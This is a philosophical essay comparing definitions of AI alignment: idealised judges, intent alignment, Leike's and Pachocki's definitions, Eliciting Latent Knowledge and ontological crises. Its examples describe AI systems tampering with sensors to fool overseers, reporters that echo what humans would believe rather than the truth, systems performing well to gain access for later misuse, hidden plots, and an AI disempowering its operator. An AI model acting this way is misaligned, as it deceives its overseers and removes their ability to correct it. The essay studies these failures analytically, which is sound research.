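In *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978), Robert Shope described a general problem with definitions that rely on an "if". Making the "if" true may change the facts the definition was about. For example, suppose a definition calls a system aligned if it does what an engineer who knew the state of every joint would want for herself. She would have no use for inspection hatches, so a system that leaves them out would count as aligned. But the town's engineers need hatches because they do not know the state of every joint.

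Railton's account avoids this because it depends on what A+ would want A to want. The all-knowing engineer can see that her ignorant counterpart needs hatches and would want her to insist on them. Similarly, an ideal judge who knew that an AI system was harmless would not need an off switch, but she could still want one for people who cannot know this.

This repair works when idealisation changes what the judge needs, but less well when it changes what she cares about. *Formalizing value extrapolation* acknowledges that a person who found himself among infinitely powerful computers would soon realise that he was hypothetical, and that his view of how much hypothetical people matter might then change. If it did, the goal would come from someone whose values had shifted because of the thought experiment. One commenter worries that a person confined for years to answer a moral question might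 give the wrong answer out of spite. The author replies that the person could use the computers to create pleasant surroundings and company. Another commenter objects that he would first have to organise a whole society and prevent its values and his own from drifting, which is too much for one person.

### Whether an ideal self can compare every life

Full-information accounts of a person's good require a comparison between the lives she could lead. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that anyone could make this comparison. To know what a life is like, she may have to experience it herself, and some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives. Someone who has lived in a modern city cannot find out what it is like to grow up Amish and know nothing else. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones.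 She might lose her memory between lives and recover all the memories at the end, but it is unclear whether she could then compare the lives fairly.

Connie Rosati raises a related difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). A person's character affects what she can appreciate. If a shy woman's ideal self keeps her temperament, it may never grasp what is good about a life on the stage. If it loses her shyness, she can reasonably ask why its preferences should count as hers.

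A defender of these definitions can reply that many decisions don't need a judge who has lived every life. The engineer needs only one more fact to reject the weak joint, and she remains recognisably herself after learning it. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a short-distance extrapolation, and he advises people helping a friend not to extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree with. This answers Rosati's objection in cases like the bridge, but it is less convincing for decisions about how everyone will live, which coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was meant to guide.

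### Two orders of reflection, two verdicts

Even a judge who has every relevant fact may reach a different verdict if she considers the facts in a different order. Suppose a councillor has to choose between a low bridge and a high one. Let $w$ be the weight she gives the meadow, from 0 to 1. She chooses the high bridge if $w$ is above 0.5 and the low bridge if it is below. She starts at 0.5 and reads two accurate essays. The one about what a clinic could do with £4 million halves $w$, and the one about what the meadow has meant to the town moves $w$ halfway towards 1. If she reads the clinic essay first, $w$ ends at 0.625 and she chooses the high bridge. If she reads the meadow essay first, $w$ ends at 0.375 and she chooses the low bridge.

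| Order | After the first essay | After the second | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, then meadow | 0.25 | 0.625 | High bridge |
| Meadow, then clinic | 0.75 | 0.375 | Low bridge |

She has the same information either way and has made no factual mistake. Reading on doesn't help, because if she keeps alternating between the essays, $w$ ends up moving between one third and two thirds, depending on which she read last.

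An ideal judge might notice that the latest essay has too much influence and correct for it. But if the councillor averages one third and two thirds, she returns to 0.5. Order can also matter when the first argument has the lasting effect. If she reads about the clinic first, she may adopt the principle that public money should go wherever it saves most lives, and then dismiss the meadow essay as sentimental. If she reads about the meadow first, she may conclude that some places are not for sale and apply the clinic argument only to things that are for sale. In either case, she could defend her verdict with the principles she adopted while reading.

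Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel might regard reading it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would call what she gained an insight. Idealising her judgement must either include reading the novel or leave it out, and which option she thinks is right will depend on whether she has already read it.

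Yudkowsky would treat such disagreement as "spread", and the AI would leave the choice open. On this view, a system is aligned or misaligned only where every reasonable order of reflection gives the same answer. This is more honest than picking an order at random, but the council still has to choose which bridge to build.

### Carlsmith on choosing among idealisations

Carlsmith begins with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a slot in its software. Anyone can read the slot to learn what Clippy values, and can check that the text hasn't changed after making Clippy cleverer. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions that often conflict. Idealisation therefore has to produce their values rather than preserve them, and nobody can compare the result with an original.

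Full information might also turn a person into something she wouldn't recognise. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines that compute something the actual Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe can say only that this something is kind of like happiness, and it probably isn't conscious. The actual Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious, or he may have become an alien with Joe's memories. We would need a reason to trust the procedure that produced him to decide which is true.

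Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure, $I$.

The conditions for idealising a judge could be chosen independently of the person being idealised. Full information is the best candidate, because a fully informed person has nothing left to learn about the world. But if facts alone can't determine what people should want, knowing all of them won't settle a conflict between two desires. Anyone who adds further requirements, such as empathy, calm or consistency, is making a value judgement.

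The actual person could choose the procedure for idealising her, but she may be as torn about procedures as she is about meadows. It is also unclear why her opinions about how to reflect should overrule everything else she cares about. And any procedure she chose would count as the right one, even if she had happily agreed to stare at a pattern of pixels that would reprogram her.

Letting the idealised judge, $I(J)$, choose the idealisation procedure $I$ is circular, because nobody can identify her without already having $I$. The definition could require only that $I(J)$ endorse the procedure that produced her, but too many procedures would pass. For example, someone brainwashed into making paperclips her highest goal would probably be glad of it.

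Defining wisdom as whatever a wiser version of oneself would choose is circular. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem and proposed starting with a person as she is now, then asking what definition she would choose if she knew more and thought faster. She can then put the question to that version of herself, and so on. This breaks the circle, but Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers must choose the first step, and that different starting procedures might settle into different end states, each best by its own criterion. Carlsmith also finds it hard to say where the checking should stop. If the standard is what ten copies of him would conclude after a thousand years, he wonders why it isn't a hundred copies and a billion years.

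Carlsmith takes two replies seriously. The first is that most reasonable procedures might converge on the same values. The second is that they might diverge somewhat without much harm, just as "bald" is a useful word although nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have. For example, hardly any plausible version of Carlsmith would devote its resources to eating bricks, so doing so would be a mistake for him on almost any idealisation. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* casts doubt on full convergence. It suggests that people's basic norms leave their moral views largely undetermined, and that their surroundings and the status games they play determine much of the rest.

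Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are best treated as advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self. What the friend would value under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. The actual person has to choose which advisers to trust, and that choice partly creates their values. Carlsmith adds that he hasn't fully worked this view out.

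### How much dependence on the actual judge remains

If an actual person has to choose the idealisation, the definition again depends on a limited judge, though she has much less to decide. On a simple approval-based definition, if she judges a thousand bridges, her verdicts make up to a thousand yes-or-no differences to what counts as aligned. Yudkowsky would let programmers try about three starting procedures, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He also considers a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no, which adds one bit. But one bit could decide everything, so the number of bits doesn't measure the stakes. Yudkowsky notes that Americans of 1800 would have recoiled at much of life in 2000.

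The chooser's contribution is also different. On factual matters, such as the strength of a joint, every serious idealisation leads to the same verdict, and the actual engineer's skill doesn't affect it. If idealisations disagree about the meadow because people care about different things, the chooser's preference sets the target, as it does for the railings, and this is not a defect. It is a problem, however, if she picks a procedure without understanding where it leads. Her choice then depends on her foresight as well as her values, and a better-informed chooser with the same values might have picked another procedure. In those cases the answer to the changed-judge question is again "yes".

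Idealisation reduces the dependence on limited judges but does not remove it. Little of that dependence remains for the council's bridge, but more remains for choices like galaxy Joe's. A more capable system is likely to present people with more such choices, because it can offer futures further from anything they have thought about. Nobody has run an idealisation, so nobody knows how widely reasonable ones would diverge on such questions.

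Like unlimited HCH, these definitions can hold an AI and its successor to the same standard, which is an advantage on the changed-system question. A system also can't flatter a judge who exists only in a definition, provided that her reflection takes no input from the system. But the system can still influence the actual person on whom the judge is based. To keep the standard fixed, the definition has to specify that person as she was at a particular time, before the system changed what she wants.

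## Defining alignment by what a system is trying to do

Christiano's best-known definition of alignment refers to the system's motives rather than to a judge, actual or idealised. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI $A$ aligned with an operator $H$ if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He later called this intent alignment, to distinguish it from broader uses of "alignment".

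Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what $H$ wants. The assistant is still aligned if they misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to realise that $H$ would mind it. They would still be aligned even if they built an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

Christiano's definition is deliberately narrow. He had earlier written about "the control problem", which also covers ways of containing an AI whose preferences differ from ours, such as keeping it in a secure box. He uses "alignment" to mean avoiding that difference altogether. The definition also leaves out the problem of working out what the right thing to do is, although an aligned AI would try to work that out.

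### Apples and oranges

Suppose $A$ thinks that $H$ likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but $H$ prefers oranges. Whether $A$ is "trying to do what $H$ wants" depends on how one reads the phrase. On the *de dicto* reading, $A$ is trying to do whatever $H$ wants, even though it is wrong about the fruit. On the *de re* reading, $H$ wants oranges, and $A$ isn't trying to get them. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so by his definition $A$ is aligned.

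An assistant can also be trying to do what $H$ wants *de re* but not *de dicto*. Say an orange grower pays an assistant to buy oranges for everyone, and $H$ wants oranges. *De re*, the assistant is trying to do what $H$ wants. But it would have bought oranges even for someone allergic to them, so *de dicto* it isn't trying to do what $H$ wants.

An aligned $A$ also tries to do what $H$ wants when it decides whether to ask. Christiano lists what it should weigh: how much the choice matters, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be. In a simple version, $A$ is right with probability $p$, a mistake costs $H$ an amount $L$, and a question costs $c$. Asking is worthwhile when

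$$(1-p)L > c.$$

If $A$ is 90% sure about the apples, the wrong fruit costs £2 and an interruption costs 50p, the expected loss from not asking is 20p, which is less than the cost of interrupting, so $A$ should buy apples. If it is 90% sure that the town council wants a low bridge and a mistake would cost £4 million, the expected loss is £400,000 and it should ask. But if $A$ badly underestimates $L$, it won't ask about something that $H$ cares about deeply.

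### Why more knowledge does not mean more alignment

Once somebody tells $A$ about the oranges, it buys oranges. This makes it a more useful assistant but not a more aligned one, because its aim hasn't changed. More knowledge may help the orange grower's assistant sell more oranges, but it doesn't make that assistant more aligned either.

The same reasoning applies to the bridge with the hidden joint. If the system had miscalculated, and had added the cladding because the council likes clean lines rather than to win approval, it would be aligned but a poor engineer. Teaching the town engineer to spot every weak joint would not change whether either system is aligned. So the answer to the changed-judge question is "no", as long as the council's wishes stay the same.

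The definition also does fairly well on the changed-system question, since people can hold a brilliant assistant to the same standard as a bungling one. But Christiano thinks it may be meaningless to ask whether an assistant is aligned with $H$ if it is too limited to recognise or communicate with $H$. A system that is trying to help today may stop trying after more training, and the definition would then count it as misaligned.

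The drawback of this definition is that an aligned system can still do terrible things. Christiano accepts that an AI trying to do what people want could in principle kill everyone by mistake, and he thinks any sensible definition of alignment allows this. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, says the definition divides the problem of building good AI into motivation and competence. Alignment covers only motivation, so a developer who has achieved it still has to make the system competent enough to be safe.

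### Leike's and Pachocki's definitions

In *What is the alignment problem?*, Leike defines alignment by performance. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Any failure is therefore a problem of capability, alignment, or both. If a computer restarts without saving your file, Leike counts this as an alignment problem because the computer could have saved it.

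This definition doesn't mention a judge either. The intended task is whatever the human wanted, and a system can do less than its best without anyone noticing. Leike calls aligning systems on tasks that people struggle to evaluate the "hard problem of alignment". Alignment is harder to achieve on these tasks, but its definition is the same.

The word "could" makes Leike's definition hard to apply. A customer service representative who doesn't answer your question may not know the answer, or her employer may have told her not to give it. To show that a system is misaligned, someone has to prove that it could have done better, which Leike admits is generally very hard. "Could" is also ambiguous, since $A$ was physically able to buy oranges but did the best it could given what it believed. If "could" means what a system would achieve if it were trying, Leike's definition relies on "trying" as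 well.

A system might do every task as well as it can because good work will earn it more access, which it intends to misuse. Under Leike's definition, this system has been aligned on every task so far, but under Christiano's it has never been aligned.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. He describes goal alignment as whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes trying to understand people's objectives. This is close to intent alignment. Value alignment is the ability to hold high-level principles and generalise from them, so that the AI acts reasonably even when its objectives conflict or its situation is unfamiliar or adversarial. Pachocki admits that the boundary between the two can be blurry, since an AI that truly cares about a goal has to infer the values behind it.

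Goal alignment and value alignment differ most clearly when the operator wants something bad. If the council wants a bridge so cheap that builders will probably die, a goal-aligned system might design it, while a value-aligned system should object. When Pachocki talks about the long-term importance of alignment research, he generally means value alignment. But somebody still has to choose the system's principles and decide what counts as acting "reasonably". If "reasonably" means whatever a panel would call reasonable, the definition again depends on a judge.

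| Definition | A system is aligned if | What one has to know about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | It is trying to do what its operator wants | What it is aiming at, and what it believes the operator wants |
| As well as it could | It does the intended task as well as it could | The best it could do, including abilities it has never shown |
| Goal alignment | It tries to accomplish the goal set before it | What it is aiming at in this task |
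| Value alignment | It holds good principles and acts reasonably on them in new situations | How it would act in situations nobody has tried, including when it believes nobody is supervising it |

A system may also apply only some of its principles to new situations. According to Pachocki, the agents that hacked Hugging Face followed a rule against social engineering (tricking people into giving access) but went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

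### What makes it true that a network is trying

Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise". He expects it to correspond to a more precise concept, which may not become clear until researchers have made significant progress.

He warns that it seems to be a mistake to equate what a system is trying to do with the objective that developers trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people who use contraception are not trying to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, RLHF selects a model for high scores from a reward model, but the resulting network might be trying to score highly, to help, or to do something else that happened to score well. Jha and colleagues note that, in discussions of AI takeover too, a system's goals need not be the ones its developers specified.

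A better candidate is how a system's behavior would change with its beliefs about $H$. If $A$ learns that $H$ prefers oranges, it switches to oranges, whereas the grower's assistant keeps buying oranges even if it learns that $H$ prefers apples. This test can distinguish two networks with the same training objective. But it has to include situations in which the system believes nobody is watching, or a system that serves $H$ only under supervision would pass. Responding to $H$'s wishes is also not enough, because a system can do so without trying to fulfill them. Christiano gives the example of an AI that plots to kill everyone and keeps the plot secret because it knows its operator doesn't want this.

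One could instead look for something inside the network that represents what $H$ wants and guides its choices. We would then need to know whether a more capable system has such a concept and how to detect it. Even finding one might not be enough. Pachocki describes how a model that starts out thinking "aligned" thoughts can, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to bend those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. Such a model would consult its concept of what $H$ wants but choose its actions to achieve the goal.

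The definition also doesn't specify whether a system has to serve $H$ as an end in itself. A human assistant who works mainly for her salary may still be sincerely trying to do what $H$ wants. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that systems with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If serving $H$ as a means to something else counts as trying, the system that works well in order to gain access is aligned until it stops serving $H$. Otherwise, some of the systems Carlsmith considers safe are misaligned.

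*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that scientists know little about the goals of present systems, so there may be no clear answer to whether such a system is trying to do what $H$ wants. If a network has no stable aims, the claim that it is trying to do what $H$ wants may be neither true nor false. One reviewer of Christiano's essay objected that intent alignment seems to depend on how people interpret an algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself. This is a serious gap in the definition, but better theories of how networks work might close it. An approval-based definition would still depend on the judge's skill, whatever we learned about networks.

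### What an operator wants from options she cannot understand

Christiano considers "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and treats clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. Suppose a very capable system could replace the council's bridge with a new transport scheme for the whole region that no councillor can understand. The council has no view on the scheme, so it is unclear how a system trying to do what the council wants should act.

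The system could rely on wishes the councillors already have, such as the wish to stay in charge and not to approve things they don't understand, but it would then have to give up every good scheme they can't follow. It could try to do what they would want if they understood the scheme, but then the definition depends on an idealised judge again. Or there may be no fact about what they want, in which case the definition can't be used to assess decisions where a more capable system could make a great difference.

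Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, suspects that the last possibility is common. He thinks people's values probably make sense only in a small range of possible situations and are more or less random outside it. A system that acted on the random part would not serve anything $H$ really cares about.

An operator's wishes can also conflict with each other. In his discussions with Dai, Christiano imagines an AI that effectively pursues his long-term values. It would probably disempower him in the short term to expand faster and keep him safer. He would call this AI aligned but not "corrigible", which roughly means willing to let people correct it. Yet in the same discussions he says that an aligned AI, in particular, isn't trying to disempower you. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "what you want" refers to long-term values in the first and present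 wishes in the second.

### How wrong about a person a system can be

Christiano discussed the definition with Dai before writing his essay. Dai pressed him on the case of an AI that runs very detailed simulations in which the simulated people suffer. The AI hasn't realised that its operator would object, and it doesn't ask because it doesn't see that the decision matters. Dai first thought that this AI is trying to do something its operator doesn't want. Christiano replied that it is aligned but has made a moral error.

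Dai then asked how wrong an AI can be about a person's values and still count as trying to serve her. Some errors must be too severe, but he didn't know which. For example, one assistant believes that $H$ likes apples, and another has concluded after long study that $H$ wants the house filled with gravel. Both are trying to do what they believe $H$ wants.

Dai suggested calling an AI X% aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that this definition doesn't describe what the AI does with the computing power it actually has, when its understanding of people is imperfect. He argued that no AI will know everything relevant to people's preferences, so anyone who talks about aligned AI must tolerate some mistakes, but he didn't specify how many. Nobody has given a convincing answer, and there may be no sharp boundary.

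Christiano also expects subtle but catastrophic errors by well-meaning systems to be rare. An AI needs little philosophical skill to notice that a binding agreement about all its future behaviour is a big deal, even if judging the agreement would take great sophistication, so it can ask before agreeing.

His reply is reasonable, since many useful words have vague boundaries. Willingness to accept correction could also help to draw the line, but only if $H$ would complain. An assistant that gives up its gravel theory at $H$'s first complaint is much closer to the apple buyer than one that explains the complaint away.

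### Sincere help that changes what a person wants

Dai's other objection is about operators who stop complaining. Image classifiers often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. An aligned AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or offer them options they can't resist. Even while sincerely trying to help, it could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, and moral philosophy has no equivalent of a proof checker to catch them.

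Christiano agrees that people behave badly on some inputs. He would normally describe the problem by saying that society's values will change and that people have preferences about how. An aligned AI could then try to respect those preferences. Dai answers that mathematicians want their beliefs to be true, not just to develop in a way they prefer. If there are right answers about values too, an AI could follow all of $H$'s preferences about how to reflect and still lead $H$ away from those answers.

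Christiano also suggests that some people could reflect at their own pace, away from competition and rapid change, and take control of their resources when they are ready. He thinks the main obstacle is that most people don't care whether their values drift.

Christiano and Dai disagree most about priorities. Christiano estimated that work on value drift was roughly a tenth as valuable as work on AI motivation, and was happy with about ten people on motivation for each person on drift. Dai thought that well-motivated AI corrupting human values was about as great a risk as badly motivated AI, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived soon. At the time, he counted about 20 full-time researchers working mostly on motivation and none on corruption. Both men were giving rough personal estimates.

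### A council that ends up where it did not want to go

In the following case, we assume the system is trying to do what the council wants. In January, the councillors want to keep the riverside meadow, decide planning questions at public meetings, and hear good arguments against their own views.

| Month | What the council wants | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| January | The best arguments about where to build houses | Presents both sides, and says which argument it finds sound: future residents far outnumber present ones, so their interests should decide |
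| March | Houses on the meadow | Restates the objections, waits a month, and designs the houses when the council confirms |
| June | The same principle for every open space in town | Warns that nobody can undo this, and draws up the plan when the council confirms |
| October | A say for future residents, who can't attend meetings | Replaces the meetings with its own forecasts of what those residents would want |

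By December the meadow and the meetings are gone, and the councillors are pleased. They would have rejected this outcome if they had seen it in January. Neither they nor the system noticed the mistake in the argument that persuaded them, which was to count people who would have lived just as well in the next town as if they depended on these houses.

The system deceived nobody and had no other aim. It asked before it did anything irreversible. Its error was one of competence under Christiano's definition, and it was aligned throughout.

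The definition doesn't specify a date for $H$'s wishes, so it doesn't settle whether the system was misaligned when it acted against what the council wanted in January. One could adopt Großmann's rule of fixing the target in advance. If the target is what the council wanted in January, the system was misaligned by the time it designed the houses. But under the same rule, a system would also be misaligned if it helped a council drop its plan for a riverside clinic after the council learned that the site floods every winter. To treat the cases differently, the definition has to separate good reasons for changing one's mind from bad ones, which is what the idealised judge was meant to do.

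The councillors may also have had a standing wish to change their minds only for good reasons. The system gave them a bad reason, so on the *de re* reading it acted against that wish. It still counts as aligned on the *de dicto* reading, because it was trying to honour the wish, even though it failed.

Christiano recognises the danger, but he considers it similar to misalignment rather than part of it. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he said that people who go down a bad path are "by construction now happy" with where they are, and that nobody outside the system can send them back to try again. Dai worried that readers who heard optimism about "alignment" in Christiano's narrow sense would assume that it covered the broader problem too.

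## Whether human concepts still apply inside a more capable system's model of the world

An operator usually wants something to be true of the world, whatever anyone believes. The council wants a bridge that stands up, and the owner of a diamond wants it to stay in her vault. Whether the diamond is there doesn't depend on who is judging, so a definition can leave out the judge and name the fact the operator wants. A system is then aligned if it is trying to keep the diamond in the vault, or to keep people unharmed. This is intent alignment with the operator's wish spelled out.

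But the definition also refers to the system. If a system is trying to keep the diamond in the vault, or knows that the diamond is gone, something inside it must represent the diamond. People think in terms of diamonds, rooms and thieves. A more capable system may have learned to predict the same events using different concepts (a different ontology), and it may then be unclear what in the system the word "diamond" refers to.

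### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building with more sensors and moving parts than its owner could operate. Given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, a predictor predicts the footage that would follow. A search procedure considers many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

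Some of these sequences stop thieves. Others put a convincing fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The footage looks equally good, so the search treats them alike. The owner could install more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but not enough. A sufficiently elaborate plan may still fool the cameras, and the owner would have to keep buying sensors to guard against the system that is meant to protect the diamond.

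The predictor, however, has information that the footage lacks. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because someone has tampered with the camera, its calculations must reflect the tampering somehow. What a system represents about the world, whether or not it reports it, is called latent knowledge. The owner wants to ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on that knowledge. So the developers add a second output, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions.

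### Two reporters that agree on every labelled case

To make the problem precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each describe the world with a network of variables, some observed and some inferred. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while the person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

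Let $z$ be everything the predictor has worked out, and $v$ the footage and actions that a person can see. Let $\tau$ translate the predictor's variables into the person's, let $h$ be the conclusions a person draws from $v$, and let $a_q$ read the answer to question $q$ off the person's variables. Two possible reporters are then

$$R_{\text{translator}}(q) = a_q(\tau(z)), \qquad R_{\text{simulator}}(q) = a_q(h(v)).$$

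The direct translator checks which points in space contain diamond and whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

Developers can train a reporter only on cases where people are sure of the truth. They might have a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. Here are some cases, with each reporter's answer to whether the diamond is still on the pedestal:

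| What happens | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | Yes | No | No |
| The system swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

When people label a case correctly, their conclusion $h(v)$ matches the translated facts $\tau(z)$, so both reporters give the same answer. Training corrects a reporter only when its answer differs from the label, so it corrects neither of them in these cases, and more labels of the same kind would not help. Labeling mistakes favor the simulator. If people mislabel 10 cases out of 1000, the simulator matches all 1000 labels and the translator matches only 990.

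Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would produce the simulator. It might produce either reporter, and the labelled cases would not reveal which.

Honest reporting still has a definition that doesn't depend on the judge's skill. A reporter is honest if it gives the translator's answers. If the owner learns to spot fakes, the simulator's answer in the last row changes, but the translator's doesn't. The definition uses her concepts, because $\tau$ leads to her variables, but only to fix what her question means. So the answer to the changed-judge question is "no". The training data does depend on judges, and it can't single out the honest reporter.

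### Labels from the person who planned the theft

One fix is to take the labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. An observer who looks for tampering thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the diamond "gone", so a reporter that simulates the observer now gets the case wrong, while the translator gets it right.

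The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer. It checks for all hundred weaknesses, finds number 9, and matches the operator's label. But it still uses only human concepts, so if the system corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human has discovered, the reporter will answer that the diamond is safe.

The developers could give the operator AI help, so that she learns about transistors too. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and amplification work as well as anyone could hope. Even then, training a network to predict may uncover things with less compute than any process that explains them to people. They compare AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a hypothetical model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more compute to train. An operator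 with limited compute would then never catch up with the predictor, and her labels would not cover the cases that matter.

As a last resort, people could adopt the network of variables that predicts best and use it to label cases. But that network might not contain a variable for "diamond", and then it's unclear how they could use it to label anything except the footage.

Other proposals keep the same labels and penalise the simulator for how it works. The simulator has to reconstruct a person's whole train of thought to answer one question, while the translator can look the answer up, so a penalty on computation might favour the translator. This argument holds when the predictor is small, but if its network has ten trillion variables, looking up the answer about the diamond may take more work than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some version of this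 idea works.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that compares two worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which somebody has stolen the diamond and hacked the camera. The simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. This would rule out the pure simulator. But a reporter could also earn the reward by changing its wording whenever some hidden fact changed, while still telling the owner that the diamond was safe.

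None of this shows the problem is insoluble. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one possible case where it fails, however unlikely, because they want methods that keep working at any level of capability. A developer who needed a method only for next year's system might accept some of the ones they rejected.

### Wishes about things that people never observe

The owner cares about the diamond, and the camera matters to her only as evidence. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that most human values likewise concern things that people infer and never observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out whether the friend is.

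Suppose an AI system shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that the news rarely covers. None of the pictures show the genocide, so it doesn't lower her ranking of that world. She gives a low rank to another world, where a news report shows mass graves. The system may infer that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

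Wentworth sees a conceptual difficulty in the obvious remedy, which is to serve what a person values rather than her estimate of it. Suppose she wants ghosts to *be* happy. Her wish makes sense within her model of the world, but there are no ghosts, so nothing outside the model corresponds to it. His pointers problem is to say what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to a variable in a person's model, and what "corresponds" means.

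In the language of decision theory, a person $H$ who chooses an action $a$ is trying to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_H[\,u(X) \mid a\,],$$

where $X$ stands for the variables in her model, $u$ for how much she values each way they could turn out, and $\mathbb{E}_H$ for an average weighted by her own beliefs. A more capable system would like to use its better beliefs in place of hers. But $u$ takes her variables as input, and the system's model may not contain them. If the system keeps her model it may predict badly, and if it uses its own it may have nothing to apply her values to.

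A commenter on Wentworth's essay objects that even a perfect translation would not be enough. If the system believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person whose values it holds doesn't trust that belief, its plans may be bad by her standards even though it has her values exactly right. The commenter adds that people have lost things they valued as their knowledge improved, and have views about how to handle such losses. A system should, on this account, learn those views rather than apply a general rule for matching one model to another. Part of the translation then becomes a question about the target, which brings back some of the difficulties of the idealised judge.

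### When the science behind a goal changes

The same problem arises when a single system improves its own understanding. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. The goal may have no definite meaning in the new model, and the agent can't plan until the goal has one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

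An agent whose goal concerned only its own sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the readings are only a proxy for what people care about, and the agent might manipulate them.

His own approach looks for a map $\phi$ from the new model to the old one. If $U$ assigns a value to each state of the old model, then $U(\phi(s))$ assigns one to each state $s$ of the new model. He picks the map that makes the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that the corridor has five. A simple search finds a map that sends each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one. The agent therefore still heads for the right-hand end, which is the intuitively right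 result.

The mapping is less exact in the middle of the corridor, where the new third square maps to the old second and the old third with a probability of about one half each. If the agent's goal had been to stand on the second square, the new second square would be worth 1 and the new third square about 0.5. The agent would then have a preference for standing halfway along that the programmers never expressed. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it becomes unworkable for large models.

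Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) shows how hard it is to connect a goal to a system's model of the world, even when the goal is far simpler than human values. The problem is to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The goal involves no human values, and there is no judge to flatter. The full problem has other difficulties, such as how the program should reason about itself. In a simpler version that leaves those out, the main remaining difficulty is probably connecting the goal to the program's model of the world.

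*Ontology identification*, a companion essay, supposes that a system's programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. In the system's model, carbon is a basic kind of object, type 6, and the system's goal is to have as many type-6 objects as possible bonded to exactly four others. When the system learns nuclear physics, its new model contains no type-6 objects. People would say that carbon was really nuclei with six protons all along and carry on making diamonds, but nobody has a formula that makes a program do the same.

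Suppose instead that the program can consider only universes built from indivisible atoms. To explain the results of quantum experiments, it would have to conclude that its universe is made of such atoms and contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics. It would then try to make diamonds in that outer universe and be indifferent to ours.

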